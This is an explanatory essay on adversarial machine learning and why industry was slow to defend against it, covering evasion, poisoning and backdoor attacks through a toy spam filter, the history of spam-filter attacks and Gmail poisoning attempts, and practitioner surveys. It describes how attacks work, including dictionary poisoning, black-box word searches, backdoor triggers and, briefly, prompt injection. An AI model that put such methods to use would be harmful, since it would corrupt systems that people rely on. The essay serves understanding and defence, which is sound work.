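# Why companies were slow to defend machine-learning systems against adversarial attacks

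## What are evasion and poisoning attacks, and what counts as a defence?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, which gives attackers two openings that ordinary software lacks. They can give the trained system an input designed to make it err, or tamper with the examples it learns from. Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field from 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get spam past a filter. Sixteen years later, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about such attacks for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems.

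Whether industry underestimated the threat is partly a question of fact, but it also depends on what counts as an attack, a defence and an underestimate. Researchers have not all used the same definitions.

### A spam filter and two ways to fool it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard set of definitions, most recently in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning* sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of learning at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Some notation helps distinguish evasion from poisoning. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as an email, and returns a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate". The correct label is y. Training adjusts the numbers inside f until f(x) = y for as many of the training examples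 as possible, in the hope that f will also label new inputs correctly.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model f unchanged and replaces an input x with an altered version x*, called an adversarial example, for which f(x*) ≠ y, the correct label. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data or labels, so that training produces a worse model, which makes errors even on unaltered inputs.

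A simple spam filter might give each word a weight, add up the weights in a message and flag the message if the total is above 3. In this example, "free" has a weight of +2 and "pills" +3, because both appear mostly in spam, while "meeting" has a weight of −1.5 and "thanks" −1.

| Case | Weights in the message | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original advert | free +2, pills +3 | 5 | flagged |
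| Evasion | free +2, pills +3, meeting −1.5, thanks −1 | 2.5 | delivered |
| Poisoning | free +2, pills +0.5 | 2.5 | delivered |

In the evasion attack, the spammer added two harmless words, because "meeting" alone would have left the score at 3.5, still above the threshold. In the poisoning attack, the spammer left the original message unchanged but used many accounts to report pill adverts as legitimate mail. The filter then retrained on those reports, which lowered the weight of "pills" from +3 to +0.5.

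The recipient sees the same advert in the inbox after either attack, but the company's problem is quite different. Evasion leaves the filter's accuracy on clean test messages unchanged, and the next spammer still has to find some good words. Poisoning makes the filter worse at stopping everyone who sells pills, until someone retrains it on clean data. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning attacks which degrade a whole model usually show up in routine accuracy figures. Poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs barely changes those figures and is much harder to defend against.

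A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears. Suppose the spammer slips messages containing an odd string of characters into the training data, all labelled legitimate, and the filter learns a weight of −4 for that string. Nobody else types the string, so the filter passes every ordinary test. Adding it to the pill advert lowers the advert's score to 1. This attack requires more access than plain evasion because the attacker must alter the training data first and the input later.

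Both examples involve changes that anyone can see. Much of the research on images looked instead for alterations too small for a person to notice, which left an impression that an adversarial example has to be subtle. Biggio and Roli call this the main misconception about evasion. A spammer who can add twenty good words has no reason to stop at two. They therefore write the attacker's problem as one of maximum confidence: if the true class is k, and f_j(x) is the score that the classifier gives to class j, choose x* to make

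max over j ≠ k of f_j(x*) − f_k(x*)

as large as possible, while keeping the distance d(x, x*) below some limit d_max. The early papers on deep networks posed a different problem, that of finding the smallest change that flips the label. That is a good way to study how unstable a model is and a poor way to find out what a determined attacker could do to it.

Robustness means how well a model keeps its accuracy under manipulation. On this view, it is a curve showing how fast accuracy falls as d_max increases. A classifier that is more accurate than another on clean data may become less accurate once the attacker can make even small changes.

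Poisoning also involves an optimisation problem, but with a second one nested inside it. The attacker looks for the poisoned examples that will do the most damage to the trained model, and that model is produced by minimising error on the clean and poisoned data together. Each candidate set of poisoned examples requires training the model again, so poisoning takes far more computation than evasion.

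### What the attacker knows and can do

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's internals. For the spam filter that means the list of weights, and the attack is a matter of reading off the most negative words. A neural network has no such list, but its derivatives do the same job, since they show which small change to the input would move the output most. Attacks that use them are gradient-based. (In the spam filter the derivative of the score with respect to each word simply is the word's weight.)

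In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Our spammer could open an account with the mail provider, send it fifty variants of the advert and note which ones arrive. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods can evade a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 such queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack on it and try that attack on the real target, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. White-box attacks rely on strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly to assess the worst case. Anything in between is called a gray-box attack.

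A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The spammer wants adverts delivered, does not know the model's weights but can test messages for free, controls the text completely, and can influence training only through the "not spam" button. If the provider instead trains only on messages labelled by its own staff, the mass reports have no effect, but adding words such as "meeting" and "thanks" works as well as before. Two companies can therefore run the same model and face different risks, so a company that says poisoning does not concern it may be right or badly wrong.

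The NIST taxonomy also covers privacy attacks, which extract training data or copy the model. Company surveys tend to group these with evasion and poisoning, so a respondent who worries about "attacks on AI" may be thinking of theft. For language models, the taxonomy adds prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the model reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. The older terms have largely carried over to newer models. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) still describes poisoning as putting malicious samples into a training pipeline, and it leaves out classical adversarial attacks as already well surveyed.

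### Defences in the model and around it

Some defences change the model itself. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples and trains the model on them with their correct labels. For the spam filter, this would mean training on pill adverts padded with "meeting" and "thanks", all marked as spam, until the two words lost most of their effect. A genuine message about a free lunch that used to get through because it contained "meeting" would then be more likely to end up in the spam folder. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training also makes real models more robust but less accurate, and that it requires extra computing.

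Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. The spam filter is simple enough to certify by hand. If no word in the vocabulary weighs less than −1.5, one added word cannot bring the pill advert's score below 3.5, so the filter's verdict on that message is certified against one added word. It is not certified against two, which the spammer found were enough to change the verdict. Neural networks need more complex methods. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which gives a guarantee against small changes. Formal verification analyses the network mathematically, but so far it works poorly on large networks.

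Engineers can defend against poisoning by cleaning the training data. One early method tested each new example and discarded it if adding it lowered the model's accuracy. This check might well catch false reports about pill adverts. Cleaning works better when poison makes up a large share of the data than when it is scarce and well disguised. Many defences against evasion have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

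Other defences leave the model as it is and change what surrounds it. The mail provider can limit how many reports one account may file, restrict who can touch the training data, monitor for sudden shifts in the weight of "pills", or have a person check doubtful cases. It can also employ a red team, a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) argue strongly for such defences in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after examining deployed systems with millions of users. Attackers in their tests seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component and all the model's parameters, so the paper suggests that a system should stop responding after several bad inputs. A lockout leaves f unchanged, and the same x* would still fool it, but it raises the work factor, the effort an attacker must spend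 to find x*. Most criminals will skip an attack that costs more than it brings in.

A company can also wait and react to attacks. A provider that spots a new kind of spam within hours and retrains its filter has a defence, though a check for adversarial training would miss it. Biggio and Roli accept that in some applications reacting works better than trying to prevent every possible attack in advance. A company may also decide to do nothing. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that earlier work left out both changes to the larger system and the managerial decision about whether a risk is acceptable. From outside, a considered decision to accept a risk looks just like neglect. NIST offers no standard for telling them apart, since Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of risk tolerance because it depends too much on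 the application.

A finding of "no defence" therefore depends on what a study counts as a defence. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that 22 organisations answered "no" when asked whether they secure their machine-learning systems, but elsewhere describe the same 22 as lacking the right tools, which could also be true of a firm with excellent access controls. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a study based on 15 interviews with practitioners (people who build, run or secure machine-learning systems), used a far looser standard, counting anything that makes an attack harder. By that standard, 13 of the 15 interviews mentioned some defence. All 13 included ordinary security such as passwords or encryption, but only eight included a measure specific to machine learning. Often that measure was there for another reason. Several companies, for example, had people in the loop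 without any thought of attackers. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and counted between zero and seven mitigations per organisation, including documentation and incident response. A firm with locked-down training data, a human checker and an incident plan but no robust model could easily be classed as undefended in the Microsoft interviews and as reasonably well defended in the other two studies.

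### Three meanings of "underestimated"

The charge that companies underestimated adversarial attacks can mean that they did not know of them, that they knew of them but judged the risk small, or that they judged it serious and still did not act. People often wrongly treat these as the same. A company that has never heard of poisoning has made no estimate of the risk. A company that ranks poisoning below phishing has underestimated it only if the risk was in fact larger. A company that calls the threat serious but funds nothing may have estimated it correctly and been held back by its budget, its skills or the available tools.

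People who don't know about these attacks are unlikely to mention them before an interviewer explains them. Grosse and colleagues asked participants for their most pressing security challenges before naming any attack. About 130 people replied, mentioning poisoning seven times and evasion three times. This suggests ignorance, but people can know of an attack and have bigger worries. A direct question about knowledge gives better evidence, and in the Microsoft interviews 5 of 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. False beliefs are stronger evidence still. Many of the security analysts whom Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that the popular machine-learning libraries were already hardened against attack, which nobody who knew the subject would have believed.

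To show that a company knew about the risk and judged it small, one needs reasons that fit its own system. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, the most common reason participants gave for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not get at the training data, which is a simple threat model that someone could check. A company that has judged the risk should also have more protection where it expects more trouble. In the same survey, the number of mitigations did rise with the estimated risk of attack, though a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the judgement came first. Some low ratings are less convincing. Five of the replies that dismissed evasion were about training data, which evasion does not alter. About half of the practitioners in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* doubted that attackers had the motive or the means. One had "a hard time imagining" what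 an attacker would gain, but that remark doesn't show whether the practitioner had thought about it carefully.

To show that companies saw a serious threat and failed to act, we would need evidence that the same organisation rated the threat as high and did not act on it, ideally after somebody turned down a proposal to do so. The Microsoft interviews come close. All 28 organisations called the security of AI systems important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. However, it is easy to tell an interviewer that security is important, and one analyst in the same study said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic", which sounds more like a low estimate of the threat than a failure to act on a high one. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023) starts from this gap. It observes that both companies and academics consider the attacks serious,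 yet most organisations protect themselves poorly. The usual explanation is a lack of knowledge, but why defences go unbuilt in industry projects was still an open question when the study began.

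## Which companies met these attacks first, and how did they respond?

Companies that filtered email ran into evasion almost as soon as they began to use machine learning. Graham-Cumming (2003), who wrote a free learning filter called POPFile, warned in a talk that spammers had noticed such programs and were starting to respond. His slides list eleven tricks, the first of which was to send the advert as a picture so that the filter had no words to read. Later that year, Graham (2003) described spam written to beat learned filters in *So Far, So Good*, though his own filtering rate was still above 99.7%.

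The large providers saw the same thing. Microsoft asked volunteers who used Hotmail to sort samples of their mail into spam and legitimate messages, and Microsoft's Geoff Hulten used the results to count evasion tricks. According to notes on his talk on a site run by the open-source foundation Apache, the average spam message used 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. Yahoo, Microsoft and the anti-spam firm Brightmail spoke at a conference on spam at MIT in early 2004. johnseq, who watched the webcast, noted in *MIT Spam Conference* (2004) that they were dealing with billions of spam attacks a day.

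### Attacks on spam filters, 2004 to 2006

At that conference Graham-Cumming attacked his own product, POPFile. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that when he added random words to a short spam message, POPFile delivered only 0.04% of the altered messages. In the second attack, each message contained a web bug, a tiny remote image that shows the sender when someone opens the mail. A second learning filter used this feedback to work out which added words had helped. After 10,000 messages to a single user, it had found a small set of words that got spam through.

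Few spammers would send 10,000 messages to reach one inbox, and a mail program that refuses to load remote images stops the attack completely. Atwood pointed out at the time, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, that Microsoft's Outlook Express began blocking these images with Windows XP Service Pack 2, for mail from people outside the user's address book. Microsoft said it did so because spammers used the images to confirm which addresses were active. The change gave millions of people a defence against an attack on machine learning, though nobody had labelled it as such a defence.

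The first formal treatment appeared the same year. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, started from the fact that spammers were already fooling deployed filters, and that engineers had no remedy except to keep rebuilding them by hand. They modelled the contest as a game. In naive Bayes, the type of filter they studied, the weight of a word is

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

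so a word that appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail has a weight of about 3, like "pills" in the earlier example. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the message's total below the threshold, and makes them only if

W(x, x*) < ΔU

where W(x, x*) is the cost of turning x into x* and ΔU is the gain from getting the message delivered. Part of the cost is lost sales, since an advert with enough changes no longer sells anything. The defender works out how such a spammer would behave and builds a filter that expects it. On spam data this filter did far better than one trained in the ordinary way. Biggio and Roli consider the method not very different from the adversarial training that researchers applied to deep networks a decade later.

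Dalvi and colleagues assumed a spammer who knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that unrealistic and asked what a spammer could do with only a test account, by sending messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. Meek worked at Microsoft Research, and the two trained their filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker typically had to change 23 words to get a message past a naive Bayes filter, but only 10 to get past a maximum-entropy filter, which sets its weights differently. On ordinary mail, the maximum-entropy filter was more accurate, missing 31% less spam. Finding the words typically took more than 100,000 test messages if the attacker tried a whole dictionary, and between 10,000 and 25,000 with a list of 1,000 common words.

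A companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, showed that an attacker could get spam past a filter without any feedback from it. Lowd and Meek built word lists by comparing word frequencies in public spam archives and in ordinary English. Adding 150 or fewer words from these lists got half of the blocked spam past either of the two filters they tested. An attacker who could send test messages needed 30. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them. These were laboratory filters, not the one Hotmail ran, but the result left little doubt that such attacks could work. Early tests suggested that frequent retraining would make them less effective. Lowd and Meek also complained that most evaluations of spam filters ignored the adversary.

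Vendors disagreed about how much these attacks mattered, and their views tended to follow their products. Graham-Cumming noticed that Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, said added words defeated Bayesian filters (those that estimate the probability of spam from a message's words). Process Software and Paul Graham, whose filters were Bayesian, said the trick had little or no effect. Independent tests did not settle the question. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added 100 common English words to a spam message and got 943 of 1,000 versions past a filter called SpamBayes, but none past another filter, CRM114. Critics objected that the test messages had almost no header information, on which real filters rely heavily.

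Graham-Cumming then attacked the training data by flooding a filter with messages that each contained one nonsense word. This diluted what the filter had learned about all the other spam words. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable", and that researchers should keep looking for attacks before spammers found them. His estimate of the risk was low, but he had attacked his own product and measured the results.

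Defenders mostly reacted to attacks. Wittel and Wu found little research on attacks against filters but a good deal of adjustment after the fact. Biggio and Roli describe a typical case, image spam. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside pictures. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that reads text in pictures, so spammers added visual noise like that in CAPTCHAs. Defenders then trained classifiers on how the images looked. The volume of image spam fell, and spammers moved on to other tricks. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008), a filter author at Secure Computing, complained that machine learning had sunk into the cat-and-mouse game it was supposed to end.

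### The SpamBayes experiment

Spam researchers had mostly studied how to get a bad message past a filter. In 2006 Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, took up the general problem in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which set out the kinds of attack possible against any learning system, along with possible defences. A longer version, *The security of machine learning* (2010), classified attacks by whether the attacker influences training, whether the aim is to let bad inputs in or keep good ones out, and whether the attack concerns one input or many. Attacks that keep good inputs out had received less attention. A dishonest merchant, for instance, might want a security system to block customers from reaching a competitor. The researchers traced the weakness to most learning methods' assumption that the data a system will receive resembles the data it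 learned from, which an attacker can break by controlling some of either.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues in the Berkeley group tested this by attacking a real product, SpamBayes, a free spam filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. They assumed that an organisation would retrain the filter on its incoming mail, perhaps every week. The attacker could write only the body of an email, not its headers, and the filter would always train on the attack emails correctly labelled as spam.

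The attack works because its emails are correctly labeled as spam. Each email contained tens of thousands of ordinary words, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to reject legitimate mail. Since each word raises only its own spam score, an attacker who knows nothing about the victim does best to include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 messages from a public collection and made about 1% of them attack emails, using the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. At that error rate, most users would be better off turning the filter off, which would let all the spam through.

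Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that the 1% figure makes the attack look smaller than it was. When attack emails made up 2% of messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail together. A simple check on message length might have caught them, although the group believed an attacker could adapt to it.

A second attack aimed to stop one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guessed words that the email would contain and sent spam full of them. With 300 attack emails added to a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30% of the words correctly changed how the filter classified 60% of the target emails.

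Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. The first was Reject On Negative Impact, the data-cleaning method described in the previous section, which here judged each new message by its effect on how the filter classified 50 others. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while each ordinary spam message reduced it by an average of at most 4.4. A cut-off between those figures caught all the dictionary emails and raised no false alarms on 120 ordinary spam messages. The method failed against the targeted attack because that attack affected a future email that was not among the 50.

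The other defence adjusted the filter's thresholds without changing the poisoned scores. If an attack raises the scores of all messages, spam should still score higher than legitimate mail, so a new threshold can separate them. In the test, the filter no longer classed legitimate mail as spam, but it marked nearly all the real spam as "unsure", which is of little use to users. Both tests were small and preliminary, but by 2008 anyone who ran a learning filter could read about a working poisoning attack on a popular product and a simple defence against its crudest form.

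### What Google saw in Gmail

Nelson and colleagues had noted that an attacker might do more harm by getting messages labelled as legitimate, which would put spam in the inbox. Ten years later, Elie Bursztein of Google described spammers trying this, both at RSA, a security industry conference, and in a blog post. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift what Gmail's filter classified as legitimate. Google counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how far, if at all, they moved the filter. The attempts are therefore weak evidence that poisoning worked, but they show that criminals repeatedly tried it on a large scale against a major product.

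Evasion had become a business by then. Bursztein describes black-market services that let criminals test malicious files against all the antivirus programs before releasing them, and others that disguise the files and offer a warranty. Customers needed no knowledge of machine learning, because they could pay someone else to do the testing that Lowd and Meek had simulated in 2005.

Bursztein recommends countering such testing by giving attackers as little feedback as possible, and giving it late. A system should not return detailed error codes or confidence scores, and it should limit how many attempts one account or internet address can make. Such limits create a market in fake accounts and hijacked computers, which attackers buy to get around them. Bursztein also recommends combining several kinds of detector, so that a message has to fool them all. Gmail's defenses included a reputation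 system, a large linear classifier and a deep network, and Facebook also detected spam in layers.

The advice on poisoning is equally plain:

- Cap the share of the training data that any small group of users or addresses can supply, or give less weight to each further report from the same user.
- Compare a newly trained model with the previous one on the same traffic before it goes live.
- Keep a fixed test set of known attacks and normal content, and do not launch a model that gets it wrong.

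Bursztein offers these as general advice and does not say which of them Gmail used against the four attempts. Like Reject On Negative Impact, the comparison and the fixed test set are ways to measure the harm before accepting the data. They test each retrained model instead of each message, which must take far less computation for a service of Gmail's size. They probably also share its weakness, since poisoned data aimed at an email unlike any in the test set would not change the results.

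None of this changed the learning algorithm. Bursztein had no comparable advice for the attacks on deep networks that academics were then studying, and wrote that no effective defence yet existed.

### How image recognition took over the subject

Most people who heard of adversarial examples in the 2010s did so through pictures. Biggio and Roli describe how two groups independently found the same type of attack for quite different reasons.

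In 2012, security researchers Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson (of the SpamBayes study) and Pavel Laskov published a poisoning attack on support vector machines, a widely used type of classifier. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* gave spammers who adapt to popular filters as an example of the threat. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it themselves. Their most aggressive attempt succeeded with only 0.025% of the files, and they suggested that the detector's complicated nonlinear mathematics was protecting it.

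Biggio and his colleagues suspected that the attack was too weak. Their 2013 paper evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, with a gradient-based attack, which does not require inverting a nonlinear function. It worked even when the attacker knew only the type of model and had to develop the attack on a substitute model. A year later, Šrndić and Laskov used the same method to show that PDF detectors like theirs were vulnerable after all.

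Christian Szegedy, then at Google, and his colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned about images, and were not thinking about attackers. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a different answer. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the alterations were almost invisible, a surprising result whether or not anyone ever exploited it. Their paper, released in 2013 and presented at a conference in 2014, set off a rush of research, with more than 150 papers in the two years before Biggio and Roli wrote.

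Biggio and Roli complain that many of these papers treated 2014 as the beginning of the field and rediscovered what security researchers already knew, such as the use of substitute models. They have a stake in the complaint because one of the overlooked papers was their own, but the spam papers of 2004 and 2005 show that the research began earlier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Szegedy's paper, has also explained in a talk that the two groups started from different premises.

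The early image papers were less help than the spam papers to a company deciding what to protect. The spam papers included an opponent with a product to sell, a cost for each change and a filter in real use. A product manager who first read about these attacks in the early image papers would have learned very little about who might attack the company's own models.

### Why the experience stayed with the spam teams

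No published study seems to have traced how this knowledge spread within a company, so any explanation of why it spread so slowly is an inference. Lack of contact between researchers and industry cannot be the whole explanation, because Meek worked at Microsoft, and Cisco, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Symantec helped fund the research centre that supported the SpamBayes study. Yet in 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, and shut it down after 16 hours because it had started posting racist remarks. Biggio and Roli classify this as poisoning and note that Tay was not designed to recognise misleading behaviour. The people who built Tay may not have known the lessons of Hotmail, or they may have known them and misjudged the risk.

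The most likely explanation is the inequality of Dalvi and colleagues. Spammers alter their messages because they make money when the messages get through, so a mail provider faces attacks every day, and its users complain when the filter fails. A team that builds a model to forecast demand or tag holiday photos may go years without facing anyone who gains from fooling it. Such a team has no attacks to learn from and may not need to learn about them. If this is right, some of the ignorance that later surveys found was harmless, at least until the team's model was used for something that made it worth attacking.

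Secrecy probably played a part too. If keeping information from attackers is itself a defence, a company has good reason not to publish its defences. Bursztein's list of Gmail's detectors ends with "a few other secret techniques". The smaller firms that would have benefited most from such details were also the least likely to learn them.

Inconsistent terminology may have slowed defenses as much as secrecy did. Spam teams retrained their filters, limited suspicious accounts and blocked remote images, but they thought of this as fighting spam. Graham-Cumming used "poisoning" for almost any attempt to confuse a filter with extra words, including attempts that never touched its training data. An engineer who searched for "adversarial examples" ten years later would have found altered images and little mention of email.

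A simpler explanation is that few product teams outside spam filtering, one of the first large-scale uses of machine learning, had a model to defend in 2005. When other teams began building models in the following decade, many used methods from image recognition, where researchers trained and tested on fixed collections of pictures and nobody was trying to fool the models.

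## What did companies say when researchers asked about the threat?

Most of the evidence on companies' attitudes to these attacks comes from five studies, in which researchers questioned about 300 people in total. None of the samples was random, and the people who agreed to answer probably knew more about the subject than those who declined.

The Microsoft interviews were the earliest. At each of the 28 organisations, Siva Kumar and colleagues spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Eighteen organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields where security is a routine concern, such as cybersecurity, healthcare, banking and government. All had fairly mature machine learning and none was a start-up, so if many companies had defences in 2020, this sample should have included some of them. Three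 organisations said they secured their models.

The paper contains some arithmetic slips. Its introduction gives the number of organisations without the right tools as 25 of 28 instead of 22 of 25, probably because it counts as unprotected the three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. The tables of industries and most feared attacks each add up to 29 organisations instead of 28, although each organisation could name only one attack. These slips matter little, since the unprotected share is between 79% and 89% whichever figures one uses. A bigger worry is that Microsoft sells machine-learning services and the team wrote partly to persuade researchers to build better tools, so the team had some reason to stress how few existed.

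For *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed practitioners online between July and October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who followed the link, 94 finished the questionnaire, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. Grosse and colleagues also give 83, but Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, give 72 and call them interviews. Most respondents worked in Europe, and 59% had only one to three years' experience of machine learning. The researchers offered no payment and accepted that this might attract people who already cared about security.

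For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022; first circulated as *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people for about 40 minutes each, all at European firms with fewer than 200 staff. Two large multinationals declined to take part after internal risk assessments. Bieringer and Grosse date the interviews to 2019 but say they had to hold them online because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the year must be a mistake.

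The same two researchers led the largest study, a survey of 139 practitioners. They found most respondents by sending direct messages in online communities, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library for testing models against attack. As many as 35 of the 139 were academics with no industry experience. Nine other people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or thought the subject did not concern them. The survey was meant to measure ignorance, so their absence probably biased the results.

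### What practitioners knew

Boenisch and colleagues named four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and briefly explained each in case respondents knew the attack but not its name. Of the 83 respondents, 24% had never heard of any of the four. More than half had heard of each attack. In the Microsoft interviews, only 5 of 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge, but that requires more than having heard of an attack. One organisation told the Microsoft team that ordinary software attacks were "a known unknown", whereas attacks on its models were "unknown unknown".

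Between 10% and 20% of the 83 respondents had gone further, though it is unclear how. The questionnaire asked whether they had taken measures against each attack, but Boenisch and colleagues report that they had carried out the attacks themselves, for instance to test a defence.

The team also combined 13 questions about attacks and defences into an awareness score between 0 and 1. The median score was 0.39, and the team concluded that awareness was fairly low. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a score of 1 belongs to the best-informed person in the sample, who may not have known very much. The median shows only that the typical respondent knew a good deal less than that person. The score is more useful for comparing respondents. It rose with years of experience in machine learning (a correlation of 0.36), but the researchers found no significant link with academic degree or company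 size.

Awareness was also almost unrelated to how important respondents thought security was, with a correlation of only 0.07. About 65% called it important or very important to secure their models, but the introduction had said the survey was about security awareness, which may have raised the ratings. The paper's title comes from a respondent who had never thought about securing the systems, but the full remark is less damning because the main reason was that they were for research and not for production.

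In interviews, Bieringer and colleagues asked 15 participants each to draw a machine-learning project on a digital whiteboard, from the data to the finished product, and to mark where it might be attacked. The interviewers described specific attacks only afterwards. Five participants did not mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers did. One participant, at a healthcare firm, marked no threats on the drawing and said "we do not really protect the machine learning part".

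Others thought about threats but confused attacks on a model with ordinary break-ins. Discussing evasion, one participant said an attacker would have to know "which keys we use", apparently meaning cryptographic keys or access tokens. Another took a backdoor to mean malicious code in a Python library. A participant who worked on retail systems thought that to poison the model "you would have to get through the Google cloud infrastructure". Passwords and cloud security don't stop someone from submitting poisoned data by the normal route, as spammers did when they reported their own mail as "not spam".

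Confusing the two kinds of attack is sometimes harmless. If a company trains only on data its own staff collect, an attacker would have to break in first, so a practitioner there is right to worry about passwords. But a practitioner who cannot tell the two kinds apart cannot know whether the company is in that position. Six of the 15 told the interviewers they felt unsure about the subject, including three who had not brought it up themselves. Several asked afterwards about defences.

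### The attacks that worried them

Siva Kumar and colleagues showed each organisation a list of eleven attacks and asked which would affect it most. Poisoning got the most choices, with 10, and backdoors got four. Attacks that copy the model or extract private data from it together got 13. Adversarial examples got two, though they had been the main subject of academic research for years. No organisation chose adversarial examples in the physical world, and the Microsoft team suggested that this was because none of them made things like cars or drones. The team thought the notoriety of the chatbot Tay might explain the fear of poisoning, and a financial technology firm that used models to recommend products mentioned Tay by name.

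Poisoning also came first when the 139 practitioners rated how relevant each attack was to their work. However, Grosse and colleagues showed the attacks in a fixed order with poisoning at the top, and they suspect that respondents tired and gave later attacks less thought. Kakkad and colleagues' study included eight professionals who knew neural networks. Five of them thought poisoning best described how someone would attack a neural network, and two chose altered inputs. Each of the three results is weak, but it would be odd for all of them to be wrong in the same direction.

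Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack among the real ones to check whether people who knew little about the subject would call any frightening description relevant. In the made-up attack, altered training data deletes a model that has not been trained yet. A few respondents were very concerned about it, but respondents overall rated it far below the real attacks, so most must have read the descriptions and thought about them. People who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning rated all the real attacks higher than other respondents did, but their ratings of the fake one did not differ significantly.

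The 15 respondents who worked for IT security companies were significantly more worried than everyone else about backdoors and evasion. Like the spam teams, these companies face opponents who can make money from successful attacks. The researchers compared healthcare workers with the other respondents on only one threat, that an attacker could tell whose records a model had learned from, and found no difference.

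### The attacks they had seen

Of the 139 practitioners, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems. When Grosse and colleagues asked these 24 to describe the most severe case, only five described an attack on a model. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave no usable description. The 17.3% figure is therefore not the rate of attacks on machine learning, although people often quote it that way.

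Only three of the five, about 2% of all respondents, reported what looks like a deliberate attack on a model. One, whose system dealt with job applications, reported that "users spam to optimize their strategy for job search". Another wrote vaguely of systems that someone had retrained to give false outputs. The third gave the most detailed account, which described poisoning by insiders. A partner company's employees, who labelled training data and feared that automation would replace them, were stalling or sabotaging the work. The other two respondents reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

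The true number could be higher, because each person described only one incident and eight of them had seen more than four. One respondent not counted among the five said, in answer to a later question, that users tested comments to learn what set off a spam filter and then shared the results. Lowd and Meek had described this kind of black-box evasion in 2005. Someone at a cybersecurity firm told Bieringer and colleagues about "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud using gaps in the AI", and added that the criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

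Companies may also have missed attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers had no means of detecting or responding to an attack on a machine-learning system. A company that cannot detect attacks will report none, so the low count is poor evidence that attacks were rare, though it helps explain why people expected so few. Of the 139 practitioners, 49.6% rated the risk of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high.

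### Reasons for dismissing the threat

Grosse and colleagues let respondents explain in their own words why an attack did or did not matter to them. Fifty-one people gave reasons for thinking poisoning irrelevant and 49 did so for evasion. These were the most common:

| Reason | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot get at the data | 14 | 11 |
| The attack does not fit how the company uses the model | 9 | 10 |
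| No attacker would have a good enough motive | 8 | 7 |
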